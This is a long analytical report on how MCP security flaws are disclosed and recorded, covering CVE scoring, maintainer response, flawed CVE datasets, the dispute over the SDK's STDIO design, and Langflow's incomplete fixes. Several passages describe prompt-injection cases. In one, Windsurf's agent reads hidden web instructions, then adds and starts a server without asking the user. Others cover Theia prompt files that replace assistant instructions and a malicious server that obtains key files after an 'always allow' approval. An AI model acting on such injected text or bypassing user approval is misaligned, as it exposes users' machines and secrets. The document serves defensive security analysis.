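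A single deadline works worst when many products share a flaw. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, relays researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin's account that Google, JPMorgan, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and an Indonesian city all fixed the same SSRF flaw in their MCP servers. The first public fix can show attackers what to look for in the other products, so the finder has to either ask the fastest maintainer to wait or leave users of the unfixed products exposed.

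A default deadline with exceptions seems better than a rigid deadline or none. It makes sense to extend the deadline when a maintainer is working on a fix and can say when it will be ready, and to publish earlier when attacks have begun or when the project is clearly abandoned and waiting will not help anyone. Laws may also set reporting deadlines for manufacturers.

### CVE-2025-6514 in mcp-remote

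The best-known flaw in MCP software, which was in mcp-remote, went through this process without much difficulty. Mcp-remote lets a host that supports only local servers connect to remote ones. The host starts it as though it were a local STDIO server, and mcp-remote relays the messages over HTTP. JFrog, a company that sells software for managing and securing program packages, wrote in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) that the tool became popular because remote servers had appeared while most clients could still connect only to local ones.

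If a remote server requires a login, it sends mcp-remote the address of its login page, which mcp-remote opens in the user's browser. Versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 did not check that this was a web address. The official TypeScript SDK, which mcp-remote used for this step, only required the text to have the general form of an address, and an address can also point to a program on the user's machine. mcp-remote then gave the text to a common library for opening links. On Windows, this library passed it to PowerShell, a command interpreter, which can run part of the text as a command.

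A malicious server could therefore run arbitrary commands on the computer of anyone who connected to it through mcp-remote on Windows. On macOS and Linux, JFrog could start programs but had only limited control over their inputs. A user who connected to a legitimate server without encryption could also be attacked, because someone on the same local network could replace the server's reply with their own.

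The attacker's text passed through the SDK, mcp-remote and the link-opening library, but the CVE record lists only mcp-remote. That is fair, since the instruction to open an untrusted address came from mcp-remote, but the record therefore doesn't cover other clients that make a similar mistake. Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* describes login flaws in many MCP clients, including Gemini CLI, VS Code and Windsurf, that could let an attacker run code or take over an account. In October 2026, The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* reported a flaw with the same effect in the coding tool OpenCode on Windows, which has since been patched.

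JFrog's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), the company's formal advisory, credits the discovery to its researcher Or Peles. JFrog is a CNA and assigned the CVE number itself. CVE Program's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), the official record, shows that JFrog reserved the number on 23 June 2025 and published the record 16 days later, on 9 July. JFrog may not have told the maintainer, Glen Maddern, about the flaw on the day it reserved the number. Maddern fixed the flaw in version 0.1.16, and JFrog thanked him for the prompt fix.

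Because JFrog was both the finder and the numbering authority, it did not have to wait for another organization, and the people who wrote the record understood the flaw. But JFrog also set the severity score, and a company that sells security products benefits when its discoveries look serious.

The score was 9.6 out of 10. JFrog judged that an attacker could act over a network, without special conditions and without an account, but needed the user to connect. It rated the possible damage to the secrecy, accuracy and availability of data as high, and judged that the damage extended beyond the vulnerable program. Under CVSS 3.1, these choices give an impact value of about 6.05 and an exploitability value of about 2.84. When damage extends beyond the vulnerable program, the formula also multiplies the sum by 1.08:

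1.08 × (6.05 + 2.84) ≈ 9.6

If JFrog had judged that the damage stayed within the same security boundary, the score would have been 8.8, which is high rather than critical. Reasonable people could disagree about the boundary because mcp-remote already runs with the user's permissions, but in either case a stranger could take control of the machine.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added its own assessment 24 minutes after publication. CISA recorded no exploitation and judged that attackers could not readily automate the attack, but rated the technical impact as total. The assessment reflects what CISA knew that afternoon, so it does not show whether anyone exploited the flaw later.

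JFrog, which found the flaw, offers no mitigation in its formal advisory. Its longer article recommends updating or, if that is not possible, connecting only to trusted servers over an encrypted connection. A user who could not update at once would have needed the article.

Reports about the flaw often mention 437,000 downloads of mcp-remote, though JFrog's article and advisory give no download count. The figure is high enough to show that the flaw deserved attention, but it doesn't measure how many people were at risk. The instructions for mcp-remote had hosts start it with npx, a command that fetches a package when the machine has no saved copy, so one person may account for several downloads. Automated build systems add more. A total over a package's lifetime can also include versions without the flaw.

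Of the people who ran an affected version, only those who connected to a malicious server, or connected without encryption on a network with an attacker, were open to attack. Someone who used mcp-remote only for an employer's encrypted server was at little risk unless an attacker took over that server. A download count can also be too low, because a company may download a package once and copy it to a thousand machines. A better estimate, which nobody appears to have published, would need the number of active installations by version and operating system, and the servers they connected to.

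Low download counts also need careful interpretation. ecosyste.ms' *Markdownify MCP Server allows Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) via the Markdownify.get() function* lists 75 downloads in a month for the package and no known fixed version. The flaw probably exposed far fewer people than the one in mcp-remote, but the people it did expose had no update to install.

### Padilla's 68 advisories

JFrog dealt with one flaw and one responsive maintainer, whereas Padilla, working alone, wrote 68 advisories in about ten weeks. Each advisory gave the affected versions, steps to reproduce the flaw, a CVSS score and a recommended fix. Padilla submitted most of them through GitHub's advisory system, which notifies a project's maintainers. Most of the maintainers were individual developers, and many had no SECURITY.md file, security contact or procedure for handling a report.

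When Padilla wrote the paper, 19 of the advisories were public and 49 were under embargo. An advisory became public once the maintainer had acknowledged it or 90 days had passed, so publication does not mean the flaw was fixed. The paper does not give a count for each reason. Elsewhere it describes 90 days as a minimum before any publication, which is hard to reconcile with publishing an advisory once the maintainer acknowledges it.

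Some maintainers acknowledged the report and released a patch within 24 hours. Others did not answer for weeks, and some had abandoned their repositories while copies of the server were still running in public. Padilla calls these observations preliminary and does not say how many maintainers were in each group. They still show why a single disclosure timetable works badly, since 90 days is far longer than the fastest maintainers need and no embargo, however long, will lead to a fix for an abandoned project.

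Padilla planned to publish a batch of the most important advisories in October 2026 and to report response rates and repair times later. An embargo that began on the day of the last scan, 24 July, would have ended on 22 October. As of early December 2026, no account of what happened to the 49 seems to have appeared, so it is not known how many of the 68 flaws maintainers have fixed.

Sun and colleagues had obtained CVE numbers for 67 of their 106 flaws, which shows that a small team can get many findings into the public record. Neither number measures how many servers became safer. A finder who automates discovery and drafting can produce reports faster than volunteers can read them, and each additional report then mainly adds to the queue. Even a popular project can be slow to acknowledge a report, as the agent-building tool Langflow was.

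Public vulnerability records often include a maintainer's failure to respond. GCVE's *GHSA-q5xx-fxv3-xxqf* (2026) covers a template injection in datapizza-ai, a framework for building AI applications, and states that the vendor did not respond to early contact. The listing site releasealert.dev has similar notes on MCP servers. One project had not replied to an issue report, and the exploit was already public. In another case, a fix for an SSRF flaw in the directus-mcp server was still awaiting the maintainer's acceptance.

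Publishing a flaw that has no fix still lets users and registries respond, provided that whoever installs the software checks the record. That check is becoming less certain. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports that coding agents install discontinued servers they know from their training data, including some with high-severity flaws.

### What a set of CVE records can show

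Researchers often use CVE records to study which flaws are common and whether the number is growing. To build a clean collection for this purpose, He et al. searched records from January 2025 to February 2026 for "MCP" and "Model Context Protocol", then removed entries in stages.

| Stage | Records left |
|---|---|
| Initial search | 119 |
| After removing duplicates and reserved or rejected numbers | 108 |
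| After removing other meanings of "MCP" | 36 |
| After removing passing mentions of the protocol | 28 |
| After removing incomplete or unconfirmed records | 24 |

Two thirds of the 108 usable records were unrelated to the protocol, because "MCP" is also an abbreviation in fields such as chip packaging and industrial control.

The filter made mistakes in both directions. He and colleagues classify CVE-2025-68205, one of the 24 remaining records, as a flaw in an MCP server, but CVE Program's *CVE-2025-68205* (2025) describes a bug in a Linux audio driver called nvhdmi-mcp. A programmer had swapped two entries by copying and pasting, and the driver crashed when it started. He and colleagues had two reviewers check a sample of 30 records, but the filter had excluded all 30, so the check could not catch records the filter had wrongly kept.

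The collection also lacks CVE-2025-6514. That record was public in July 2025, its description mentions MCP servers, and He and colleagues cite JFrog's article about it. They also name a critical flaw in MCP Inspector, the official testing tool, but the collection omits it. These omissions contradict their statement that the filter kept all known high-severity cases from public advisories.

He and colleagues rate 14 of the 24 records as critical and 7 as high, or 87.5% together. They warn that the sample is small and depends on what people chose to disclose. GitHub rates the three flaws in Anthropic's Git server as medium, and using its ratings for them would lower the critical and high total from 21 to 18, or 75%. Both figures cover only flaws that someone thought worth numbering, so minor flaws are less likely to be included.

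The dates are even less reliable. He and colleagues had only the year of publication for 20 of the 24 records, and their software dated each of these 1 January. As a result, 14 records appear in January 2025, only weeks after MCP's release. The researchers acknowledge this distortion but then describe seven records in January 2026 as a clear burst.

That burst results mostly from the same error. Only three of the 24 records fall outside the two Januaries, so all 20 with an artificial date must be among the 21 that fall inside them. At least six of the seven records in January 2026 therefore have no known month, and the collection cannot be used to tell whether disclosures rose that winter.

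Better dates were available in the official records for mcp-remote and the Linux driver, which give the time of publication to a fraction of a second. Researchers who want to measure growth should take dates from those records and keep the publication date separate from the dates of discovery, report and fix. The official record for mcp-remote gives the publication date but not the other three.

### Flaws that fit the records poorly

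A CVE record works best when it can name a product, the affected versions and the version with the fix. Scanning tools compare the affected versions with what a user has installed, but many small MCP servers do not have meaningful version numbers. CVELogic's *r-huijts xcode_mcp_server CVE Vulnerabilities* lists a command injection in a server for Apple's development software and gives the affected range as everything up to a particular commit (a saved state of the code). GitLab's record for @profullstack/mcp-server also gives a commit for a command injection, which it scores at 9.8. A tool that compares only version numbers may not match either record to an installed copy.

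Copies of a record can also differ from the original. The official record for mcp-remote links to the fix in Maddern's repository, while OSV's *CVE-2025-6514* (2025) lists the affected repository under a different account, punkpeye. The project may have moved, but software that identifies packages by repository could still treat the two repositories as different projects.

Some flaws never receive a CVE number. *Threat intelligence*, a small automated tracker by christbowel, lists 150 GitHub advisories that have a fix but no CVE, out of a total of 297. Its warning that scanners cannot detect software with such flaws is too sweeping, since GitLab's database includes the @profullstack/mcp-server flaw under its GitHub identifier alone. However, a scanner or census that relies only on CVE records would miss that flaw.

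A complete record may still give false reassurance. On 20 October 2026, the MCP project published five advisories for its TypeScript SDK, along with corrected versions. For three of the five flaws, developers also had to change their own code or settings (Cornelißen, 2026, *MCP-SDK*). One of these flaws could send one client's answers to another. A scanner that checks only the version would report a server as fixed once its developer updated the SDK, even if the developer had not made the other changes.

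Hosted services raise a different problem, because only the operator can install a fix. Users have nothing to update, but they need to know whether someone obtained their data before the repair. That requires the dates of exposure, which a version range does not give. The CVE Program's We Speak CVE podcast *Expected impact of the CNA Rules 4.0* explains, in its discussion of cloud services and AI, that the CVE rules do not exclude hosted services. The open company server that Zhou and colleagues found did receive a CVE number. But an operator can also repair a service quietly, and outsiders may never learn that it had a flaw.

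When the maintainer of a malicious package is the attacker, an embargo only gives the attacker time to reach more victims. There may be no safe version to recommend, and deleting the package from a registry does not remove it from machines that already have it. People who installed it need to know what it did, which keys it could read and when to replace them. Vulnerability databases increasingly list such packages separately as malware, for example under OSV identifiers that begin with "MAL", so a count of CVE records will understate this kind of harm.

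Manipulation of a model can fit the CVE scheme if a specific product made it possible. GitLab's *CVE-2026-46580* (2026) describes such a case in Eclipse Theia, a platform for building code editors. Before version 1.71.0, Theia automatically loaded prompt files from any project a user opened, and those files could replace the instructions of its AI assistant. An attacker only had to persuade someone to open a project containing malicious prompt files. The case fits the scheme because the record can name the product, the faulty behavior and a version that fixes it.

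No such record is possible for the earlier example of an email that gets an assistant to send out a private document, because the risk comes from the combination of three servers. A better model might also refuse the request without any change to the servers.

Some researchers describe these attacks in catalogs instead. *mcp vulnerability catalog* (sammorrowdrums, 2026) lists demonstrated attacks by CVE number or, where none exists, by common name. Each entry explains which MCP feature made the attack possible and whether it can be mitigated. The entries give a security team more information than a version range would, but the team has to read them itself because a scanner cannot detect a dangerous combination in an installation by comparing version numbers.

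## When the maker says the behaviour is intended

A problem can also stay out of the CVE records because the software's maker does not consider it a flaw. In April 2026 OX Security, which sells software for finding security problems in code, announced that the official MCP SDKs run whatever command they receive. Anthropic replied that this was expected. The two companies largely agree on what the SDKs do, but disagree about whether it is a vulnerability and who should fix it.

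### How the STDIO transport starts a server

The configuration for a local server supplies a command, such as the name of the Python interpreter, and arguments, such as the file that contains the server. The SDK runs the command and tries to exchange MCP messages with the program it starts. The SDK returns a connection if the program is an MCP server and an error if it isn't, but by then the command has already run. For example, a command that deletes a folder would delete it before the SDK returned the error.

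The SDK can't avoid this by testing the program first, because the program has to be running before a client can check whether it supports MCP. The SDK could only limit which commands it accepts.

Whether this is dangerous depends on who chooses the command. OX Security's technical account describes two ways to use the Python SDK. The developer can write the command into the application, so that it always starts the same server, or the application can take the command from a user, who can then run anything. This may be harmless on the user's own computer, where they could run the command anyway. But if the application runs on a company's server and takes its settings from a web page, anyone who can reach that page can run commands on the server.

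OX calls this command injection, but unlike the file name in the earlier thumbnail example, this setting is supposed to contain a command, so neutralising punctuation would not help. The mistake is letting an outsider write the command. The application has to restrict who can set it or offer a fixed choice of servers.

### The ten cases

OX's researchers first noticed the behavior in GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent that let users add their own STDIO servers. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, they suspected a LangChain adapter, then traced the cause to the official MCP code. They later made more than 30 disclosures to other projects. OX Security's public announcement, *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, lists ten cases.

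| Product | CVE number in the announcement | How an attacker sets the command | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Researcher | CVE-2025-65720 | Web interface | Reported |
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-30623 | Settings, after logging in | Patched |
| Agent Zero | CVE-2026-30624 | Web interface, no login | Reported |
| Fay | CVE-2026-30618 | Web interface, no login | Reported |
| Bisheng | CVE-2026-33224 | Web interface, with registration open to anyone | Patched |
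| Langchain-Chatchat | CVE-2026-30617 | Web interface, no login | Reported |
| Jaaz | CVE-2026-33224 | Web interface, no login | Reported |
| Upsonic | CVE-2026-30625 | Arguments to a permitted program | Warning |
| Windsurf | CVE-2026-30615 | Prompt injection | Reported |
| DocsGPT | CVE-2026-26015 | Altered network request | Patched |

Three of the ten had a patch, one had a warning, and the other six were marked "reported", which shows only that OX had notified someone.

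A product described as "patched" may not be fixed for every user. OX Security's more detailed *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* names fixed versions for LiteLLM, but for DocsGPT it lists the latest release as affected and notes a repair on the official website. Someone running their own copy of DocsGPT might therefore still have had the flaw. The advisory still lists all versions of Bisheng as affected, but says this will change.

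OX Security's announcement lists CVE-2026-33224 for both Bisheng and Jaaz, but the Jaaz entry is a mistake. The advisory gives Jaaz its own number, CVE-2026-30616, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-30616* (2026) confirms it. The Hacker News (2026) repeated the duplicate number, and the error was still in a copy of the announcement from August. INCIBE scores the Jaaz flaw's severity at 7.3, which is high, while OX rates it critical.

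The connection between CVE-2026-33224 and Bisheng is also poorly documented. In June, Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-46955* (2026), a vulnerability database entry, gave the CVE no severity score and listed the affected product as undefined. vuln.today's *Bisheng*, an October list of five Bisheng flaws, does not include it. A company that checked its software against these databases could have missed the problem.

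Upsonic, Windsurf and DocsGPT show why hiding or filtering the setting is often not enough. Upsonic allowed only certain programs, but one of them, npx, can run other commands if given suitable arguments. OX got past a similar filter in Flowise. Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent, read a web page with hidden instructions, added a new server to its own configuration and started it without asking the user. DocsGPT's interface offered only remote servers, but the program behind it still accepted a STDIO configuration if someone edited the request.

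Security reports sometimes assume conditions that never occur in practice. *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, a guide to handling AI-assisted reports, therefore recommends asking reporters to demonstrate the whole attack under realistic conditions. OX's researchers did this well by running commands on six live platforms with real users, including Letta, a service for building agents with memory.

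### Where the large numbers come from

OX's headline figures are more than 150 million downloads, more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. The announcement does not explain how OX calculated any of them.

On the page for its full report, OX Security links the 150 million figure to the MCP SDKs for Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust. But monthly SDK downloads had passed 90 million in November 2025, so the total since launch would have been several times larger than 150 million by April 2026. The figure may cover a shorter period or a different set of packages. Either way, it includes downloads by developers who wrote a fixed command into their application and were not exposed to this attack.

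The 7,000 servers are also hard to connect to the problem. STDIO servers are not publicly accessible, and a public HTTP server normally doesn't need to start new programs for its visitors. An application is at risk if it lets outsiders define a server for it to start, whether or not it is an MCP server itself. OX does give a source for one narrower count, more than 915 public Langflow installations found through Shodan.

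A later summary, OX Security's *150M+ Anthropic Downloads Exposed to Takeover*, changes the estimate of "up to 200,000" instances to "200K+ exposed servers", which turns a maximum into a minimum. The same page gives 150 million downloads in its title and 50 million in its text. The ten cases are much better evidence than any of these totals.

### What Anthropic, LangChain and Microsoft replied

In a statement to OX quoted by ITPro, Anthropic rejected the report because the attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". Anthropic added that the user can approve or deny that change.

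This reply fits a coding assistant that needs the user's approval before it edits its MCP configuration, but not Bisheng or Agent Zero, where a stranger enters the command in a web interface without the machine owner's approval. It also doesn't fit Windsurf, which made the change without the user's permission. OX also reports a broader answer from Anthropic, that the STDIO design is a secure default and that developers are responsible for checking inputs. That answer covers the web applications, but the wording is OX's summary.

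LangChain and Microsoft also called the behavior expected, according to TechTalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. LangChain said that application developers must validate the inputs they accept. TechTalks only paraphrases Microsoft's reply, and adds that makers of code editors expect users to decide which workspaces to trust.

OX's advisory lists other rejections, including from Amazon and NVIDIA, and gives three common reasons. Some makers replied that their product exists to let users run code. Others supplied only the layer that carries messages and considered its use the developer's responsibility. A third group ran the commands in a sandbox. OX accepts that a sandbox can protect other users' data, but points out that an attacker could still use the machine to mine cryptocurrency or hide the source of their traffic.

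Anthropic later changed its security policy to advise caution with MCP adapters, especially STDIO ones, but left responsibility with developers. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* describes this as Anthropic's only apparent action. OX told Anthropic it planned to publish, and Anthropic did not object.

The project's current documents take a similar position. The Model Context Protocol guidance describes the STDIO transport as "not inherently vulnerable", but warns about designs in which a separate service starts servers on a client's behalf. The maintainers explain in their security policy that the SDK does not protect a client and a local server from each other. A malicious server can already run code because the client has started it, and the policy notes that the transport "is not a sandbox". This limit is reasonable for programs that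 a user has chosen to start, but it does not settle what an SDK should do to prevent strangers from choosing which programs start.

### ARMO's comparison with Git and npm

Ben Hirschberg, chief technology officer of the cloud security company ARMO, gave the best-argued defence of the design. Hirschberg (2026), in *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”*, argues that developers' tools have long treated text in configuration files as commands. Jupyter, a popular program for data analysis, starts its language engines from a file much like MCP's. The package installer npm can run a script that a package supplies. Hirschberg argues that all of these would be vulnerable by OX's definition, so it makes more sense to compare how strongly each tool protects the user before it runs a command.

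| Feature | What the user must approve | Hirschberg's rating |
|---|---|---|
| direnv, which sets up a project's environment | The file's exact contents, again after every edit | Strong |
| MCP over STDIO in Claude Desktop and Cursor | Each server, followed by a restart | Medium |
| Automatic tasks in VS Code | The folder, once | Medium |
| Install scripts in npm | Nothing, unless the user turns scripts off | Weak |
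| Startup command in a development container | Nothing | None |

Hirschberg accepts that OX's research is sound and that the affected products had real flaws, but he objects to blaming those flaws on MCP's architecture. He compares the case with Git, which runs scripts from a particular folder by design. That behaviour is not a flaw, but CVE-2024-32002 was, because it let a downloaded project put its own script in that folder.

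This distinction is right, but it limits his comparison. The approvals in the table protect a developer working on their own machine. Most of OX's ten cases are applications with a web interface, where an outsider could start a program without any such approval. Hirschberg also recognises that agents weaken the older tools' protections. Those protections assume a person reads a configuration file before a program uses it, but an agent under prompt injection can write the file itself.

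Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE*, a critical blog post, gives OX's supporters a stronger reply than the download figures. It argues that "by design" is a weak defence when a design leads to the same critical flaw in one product after another. Other researchers had already reported five flaws with this cause, including one in MCP Inspector, the MCP project's own testing tool. If the people who maintain the protocol can make this mistake, a warning in the documentation is unlikely to prevent it elsewhere.

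### Input, promises and the cost of a fix

Whether a design is a vulnerability depends mainly on who controls the input and what security boundary the maker promised. Who can fix the problem most easily is a separate question, because the best place for a fix is not always where the flaw is.

In Bisheng, a clear case, anyone could register and set the command. An account on a web application does not normally give someone control of the computer running it, so setting the command crossed a boundary. Bisheng's maintainers could fix this in their own product without waiting for the MCP project.

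The SDK is different because it receives the command as text, with nothing to show whether a developer or a stranger wrote it. It also came with no promise to restrict commands. Anthropic therefore has a good case that the SDK itself contains no vulnerability. There is still a case for changing it, because the MCP project can change a default once, while thousands of application developers would otherwise each have to learn of the danger.

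OX has proposed that the SDK accept only servers from a predefined list, or require developers to switch on a clearly named "dangerous mode" before using other commands. SecurityWeek also reports proposals for a built-in sandbox, an end to STDIO connections that accept unchecked commands, and a security manifest for marketplace listings.

A list of permitted programs would help less than OX suggests, since OX itself got past such lists in Upsonic and Flowise. The list would also have to restrict each program's arguments, and hosts that exist to let people add servers could not use one. An explicit switch is more practical. It would not stop every mistake, because those hosts would turn it on, but a developer would have to notice the danger and a reviewer could search for the setting. A change to the SDKs would protect a project only after that project installed the new version, although OX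 claims it would instantly protect every project built on them.

The MCP project has treated an unsafe default as a vulnerability before. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66416* (2025) records that the Python SDK did not turn on protection against DNS rebinding for local HTTP servers, even though the project's guidance already advised against running such servers without authentication. Developers' failure to follow advice therefore does not always excuse an unsafe default in an SDK. That attack was easier to prevent, however, because an SDK can detect and reject requests from unexpected websites, but no similar check can identify who chose an STDIO command.

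For coding assistants, the promised boundary is the user's approval, and Windsurf crossed it by starting a server without asking. According to OX, the other assistants asked for approval at least once, although users might give it without knowing what the new configuration contained. Most makers did not count such uninformed approval as a vulnerability, which explains why only Windsurf received a CVE number from this part of OX's work.

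An approval prompt offers little protection if it hides what the user is approving. The MCP guidance requires clients with one-click setup for local servers to show the complete command, identify it as potentially dangerous and wait for explicit consent. An assistant that edits the configuration itself should meet the same standard. Even then, people may stop reading the prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may be harmless, so the figure does not measure mistakes, but Anthropic warns that people pay less attention over time.

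### "Always allow" and tools that run commands

In September 2026 OX published a similar dispute about Claude Code. *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that a malicious server first asked for a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". The server then asked for sensitive files, including a type that often holds access keys, and received them without another prompt. The test used Haiku 3.5, an old, small model.

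According to OX's summary, Anthropic replied that Claude Code is designed to behave this way once a user grants the permission. It added that a model may notice malicious content, but that this is not a security boundary. A stronger model might well have refused the second request, but by Anthropic's account users shouldn't depend on that.

The attacker controls the input here, so the case depends on what the user agreed to. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains what "don't ask again" does for different types of tool. If the prompt makes clear that approval covers every later use of a tool, Claude Code is doing what the user agreed to. If a user could reasonably think they were approving one file, the prompt is misleading and OX has a stronger case. Either way, Anthropic can reduce the risk more easily than users can, for example by limiting a permission to one folder or by asking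 again before a tool opens a file containing keys.

Tools built to run shell commands need the same analysis. If a developer installs one on their own machine and approves each command, the tool works as intended. If an operator puts the same tool on the internet without a login, strangers control the input and the operator has a serious problem, although the code has not changed. The operator can fix it by requiring a login or taking the tool offline.

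If a maker claims that its tool runs only safe commands, a way around the tool's filter is a flaw. Upsonic tried to limit commands and received a CVE number when its filter failed, while a maker that never tried can call the same result intended. Documentation should therefore not be the only test of whether behaviour is a flaw, because users also rely on what a product's interface leads them to expect.

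### One cause, many records

If the MCP project had accepted OX's report, scanning tools could have used one CVE record for the SDKs to flag every application that used an old version. Without that record, OX had to find, report and help fix the problem one product at a time.

Products that nobody examines get no warning this way. Others have an acknowledged flaw but no CVE number. OX's advisory lists Letta's flaw as unassigned, although OX had run commands on Letta's live service. A security team that searches for known flaws in the SDK will not find the STDIO behavior, and the separate records don't always make it obvious that the flaws share a cause.

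A single record, though, would have flagged every application that used an affected SDK, including those that start only a fixed command, and most of the alerts might have been false. Separate records identify the products that let outsiders choose the command. The best arrangement would probably be a general advisory from the MCP project, linked to a CVE record for each vulnerable product.

Taint analysis can also find the mistake without a CVE number, if its list of sinks includes the SDK's launch function. OX has added such a check to its commercial products, but an open rule from the MCP project would reach more developers.

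### The SDKs since April 2026

The MCP project's summary of its July 2026 release lists stateless operation, stronger authorization and updated SDKs, but none of OX's proposals and no limit on the commands that STDIO can start. Releasebot's *MCP Python SDK Updates & Release Notes* (2026) describes version 2.3.0, released on 2 October, as mostly fixes, with new options for HTTP clients. The way STDIO launches commands has probably not changed.

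The project does make changes that require developers to rewrite code. Model Context Protocol's *Migration Guide* describes several in the second major version of the Python SDK. According to Real Python (2026), the project now promises at least a year's notice before it removes a feature, or as little as 90 days when there is an active security risk. A required "dangerous mode" setting would inconvenience many hosts, but the project could introduce it gradually, starting with a warning.

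The scope of the Model Context Protocol Security Interest Group includes isolating STDIO processes and ways for clients to verify the programs they start. Verification would help a user who wants to install a genuine server, but it would not protect a web application that lets a stranger choose which program to start, because the stranger could choose a genuine but dangerous one, such as the computer's own command shell.

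## From a released fix to a patched installation

When a maker accepts a report and corrects the code, users are protected only once the fix runs on their machines. The maker first has to release it, other developers have to include it in their projects, and sometimes a hosting operator has to deploy it, and the fix can stop at any of these steps.

| Stage | What has to happen | What can stop the fix |
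|---|---|---|
| Corrected code | A maintainer changes the program | The project is abandoned, or the change misses part of the flaw |
| Package release | The maintainer publishes a new version | The fix goes only into the newest series of releases |
| Dependent projects | Developers adopt the new version | They have pinned the old one, copied the code or abandoned their fork |
| Hosted copies | The operator installs the update and restarts the service | The upgrade is disruptive, or nobody remembers the copy |
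| The user's machine | The user or the host fetches the new version | A saved copy keeps running, or the user does not know the server is installed |

Pinning a version means telling the installer to use exactly that version. In *MCP as the New Attack Surface*, Trent (2026) recommends pinning every MCP server. Pinning blocks malicious updates, but it also blocks fixes, so someone has to watch for advisories and change the pinned version by hand. Trent therefore also recommends an inventory of the components in each installation, so that a company can find the machines with a vulnerable version in minutes.

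Copied code is harder to track. A developer may paste a function from one server into another, or fork a project, which means copying the whole project and developing it separately. A fix to the original doesn't reach the copies unless someone applies it to them, and nobody does that for an abandoned fork. Scanners that match package names and version numbers may also miss the copies.

Some servers stay unpatched because their users don't know they are there. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 open-source applications that connect to MCP servers. Of these, 85.2% store their list of servers in a file, but the file has no standard name. NextChat uses mcp_config.json, while ChatMCP uses mcp_server.json on desktop and browser storage on the web. An administrator who wants to find every MCP server in a company has to know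 where each application keeps its list. Coding agents make this harder when they install servers themselves.

*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) adds that no central package system or auditing body makes people use secure versions of MCP software. Someone can therefore install a vulnerable version long after its flaw becomes public.

### Langflow's 2025 flaw

Langflow is an open-source tool for building AI agents and workflows, and IBM handles its vulnerability reports. Users can write components in Python, and Langflow has an endpoint that checks whether their code is valid. Before version 1.3.0, anyone who could reach the server could use this endpoint to run code on it, a flaw tracked as CVE-2025-3248. The endpoint did not require a login, and it ran parts of the code it was checking. Python evaluates some parts of a function, such as the default values of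 its inputs, as soon as it reads the definition, so code placed there runs even if nobody calls the function.

On 5 May 2025, CISA added the Langflow vulnerability to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, according to MITRE's *Langflow < 1.3.0 Unauthenticated RCE via /api/v1/validate/code*. CISA also judged that attackers could automate the attack. The catalog entry, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-3248*, set a deadline of 26 May to apply the fix, use another remedy, or discontinue the product. That copy lists use in ransomware campaigns as unknown, but an August 2026 copy, *Langflow Missing Authentication Vulnerability*, lists it as known. Neither copy shows how many servers attackers took over.

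Version 1.3.0 added a login to the endpoint but did not stop the checker from running code. On a default installation, the login gave little protection because Langflow's auto-login feature signed in every visitor as an administrator without a password. IBM's bulletin *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Auto-Login Bypass and Code Validation* (2 July 2026) describes how an attacker could get an administrator's token from auto-login and then submit code to the same checker. IBM assigned this combination the number CVE-2026-9198 and listed versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 as affected. An operator who had installed the 2025 fix promptly and kept the default settings was still vulnerable to almost the same attack more than a year later.

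IBM had an earlier warning about the login. On 11 January 2026, OX Security reported that anyone who opened Langflow's web interface received a session token and could use it to add an STDIO server and choose the command that started it. Langflow passed that command to the MCP SDK, which runs whatever it receives. OX tried repeatedly to contact the maintainers, but they did not directly acknowledge the report until 18 March, 66 days later. The token probably came from auto-login. If so, OX reported half of CVE-2026-9198 almost six months before IBM's bulletin.

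OX counted more than 915 public Langflow installations, so many people had put online a program that, according to OX, was designed to run locally. Auto-login is convenient on a laptop that only its owner can reach, but it lets anyone into a public server without a password. The count does not show which versions the installations ran or whether auto-login was on, so it is not a count of vulnerable servers.

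### Repairs that left an opening

The July bulletin was one of several in 2026 for flaws closely related to ones that Langflow had already repaired.

| Release | Flaw it repaired | Connection with an earlier repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3.0 | Code checker open without a login (CVE-2025-3248) | None |
| 1.9.0 | Endpoint for public workflows ran code supplied by the caller (CVE-2026-33017) | Version 1.3.0 had protected only the code checker |
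| 1.10.1 | Auto-login gave any caller access to the code checker (CVE-2026-9198) | The login added in 1.3.0 did not prevent this |
| 1.10.2 | List of blocked components was incomplete (CVE-2026-13448) | Same endpoint as in 1.9.0 |
| 1.11.2 | Some MCP callers without a key became administrators (CVE-2026-18891) | IBM describes it as an incomplete fix |
| 1.13.0 | Auto-login still gave strangers a session (CVE-2026-93680) | Earlier fixes had only shortened the life of the tokens |

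Langflow's endpoint for public workflows lets visitors run a workflow that its owner has shared, so it has to work without a login. According to the security company Rapid7's entry for CVE-2026-33017, the endpoint also accepted a replacement workflow containing Python code from the visitor and ran that instead. When Langflow repaired the code checker, a reviewer might have found this flaw by searching for every route to the function that runs code, instead of checking only the reported one.

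Langflow can offer its workflows to other applications as MCP tools, and a function decided which security settings required a key. The flaw fixed in 1.11.2 was that this function left out the default setting, "none". With a related feature turned on, Langflow treated callers without a key as the system's administrator, according to IBM's bulletin of 21 August 2026, *Langflow is affected by multiple authentication bypass, path traversal*.

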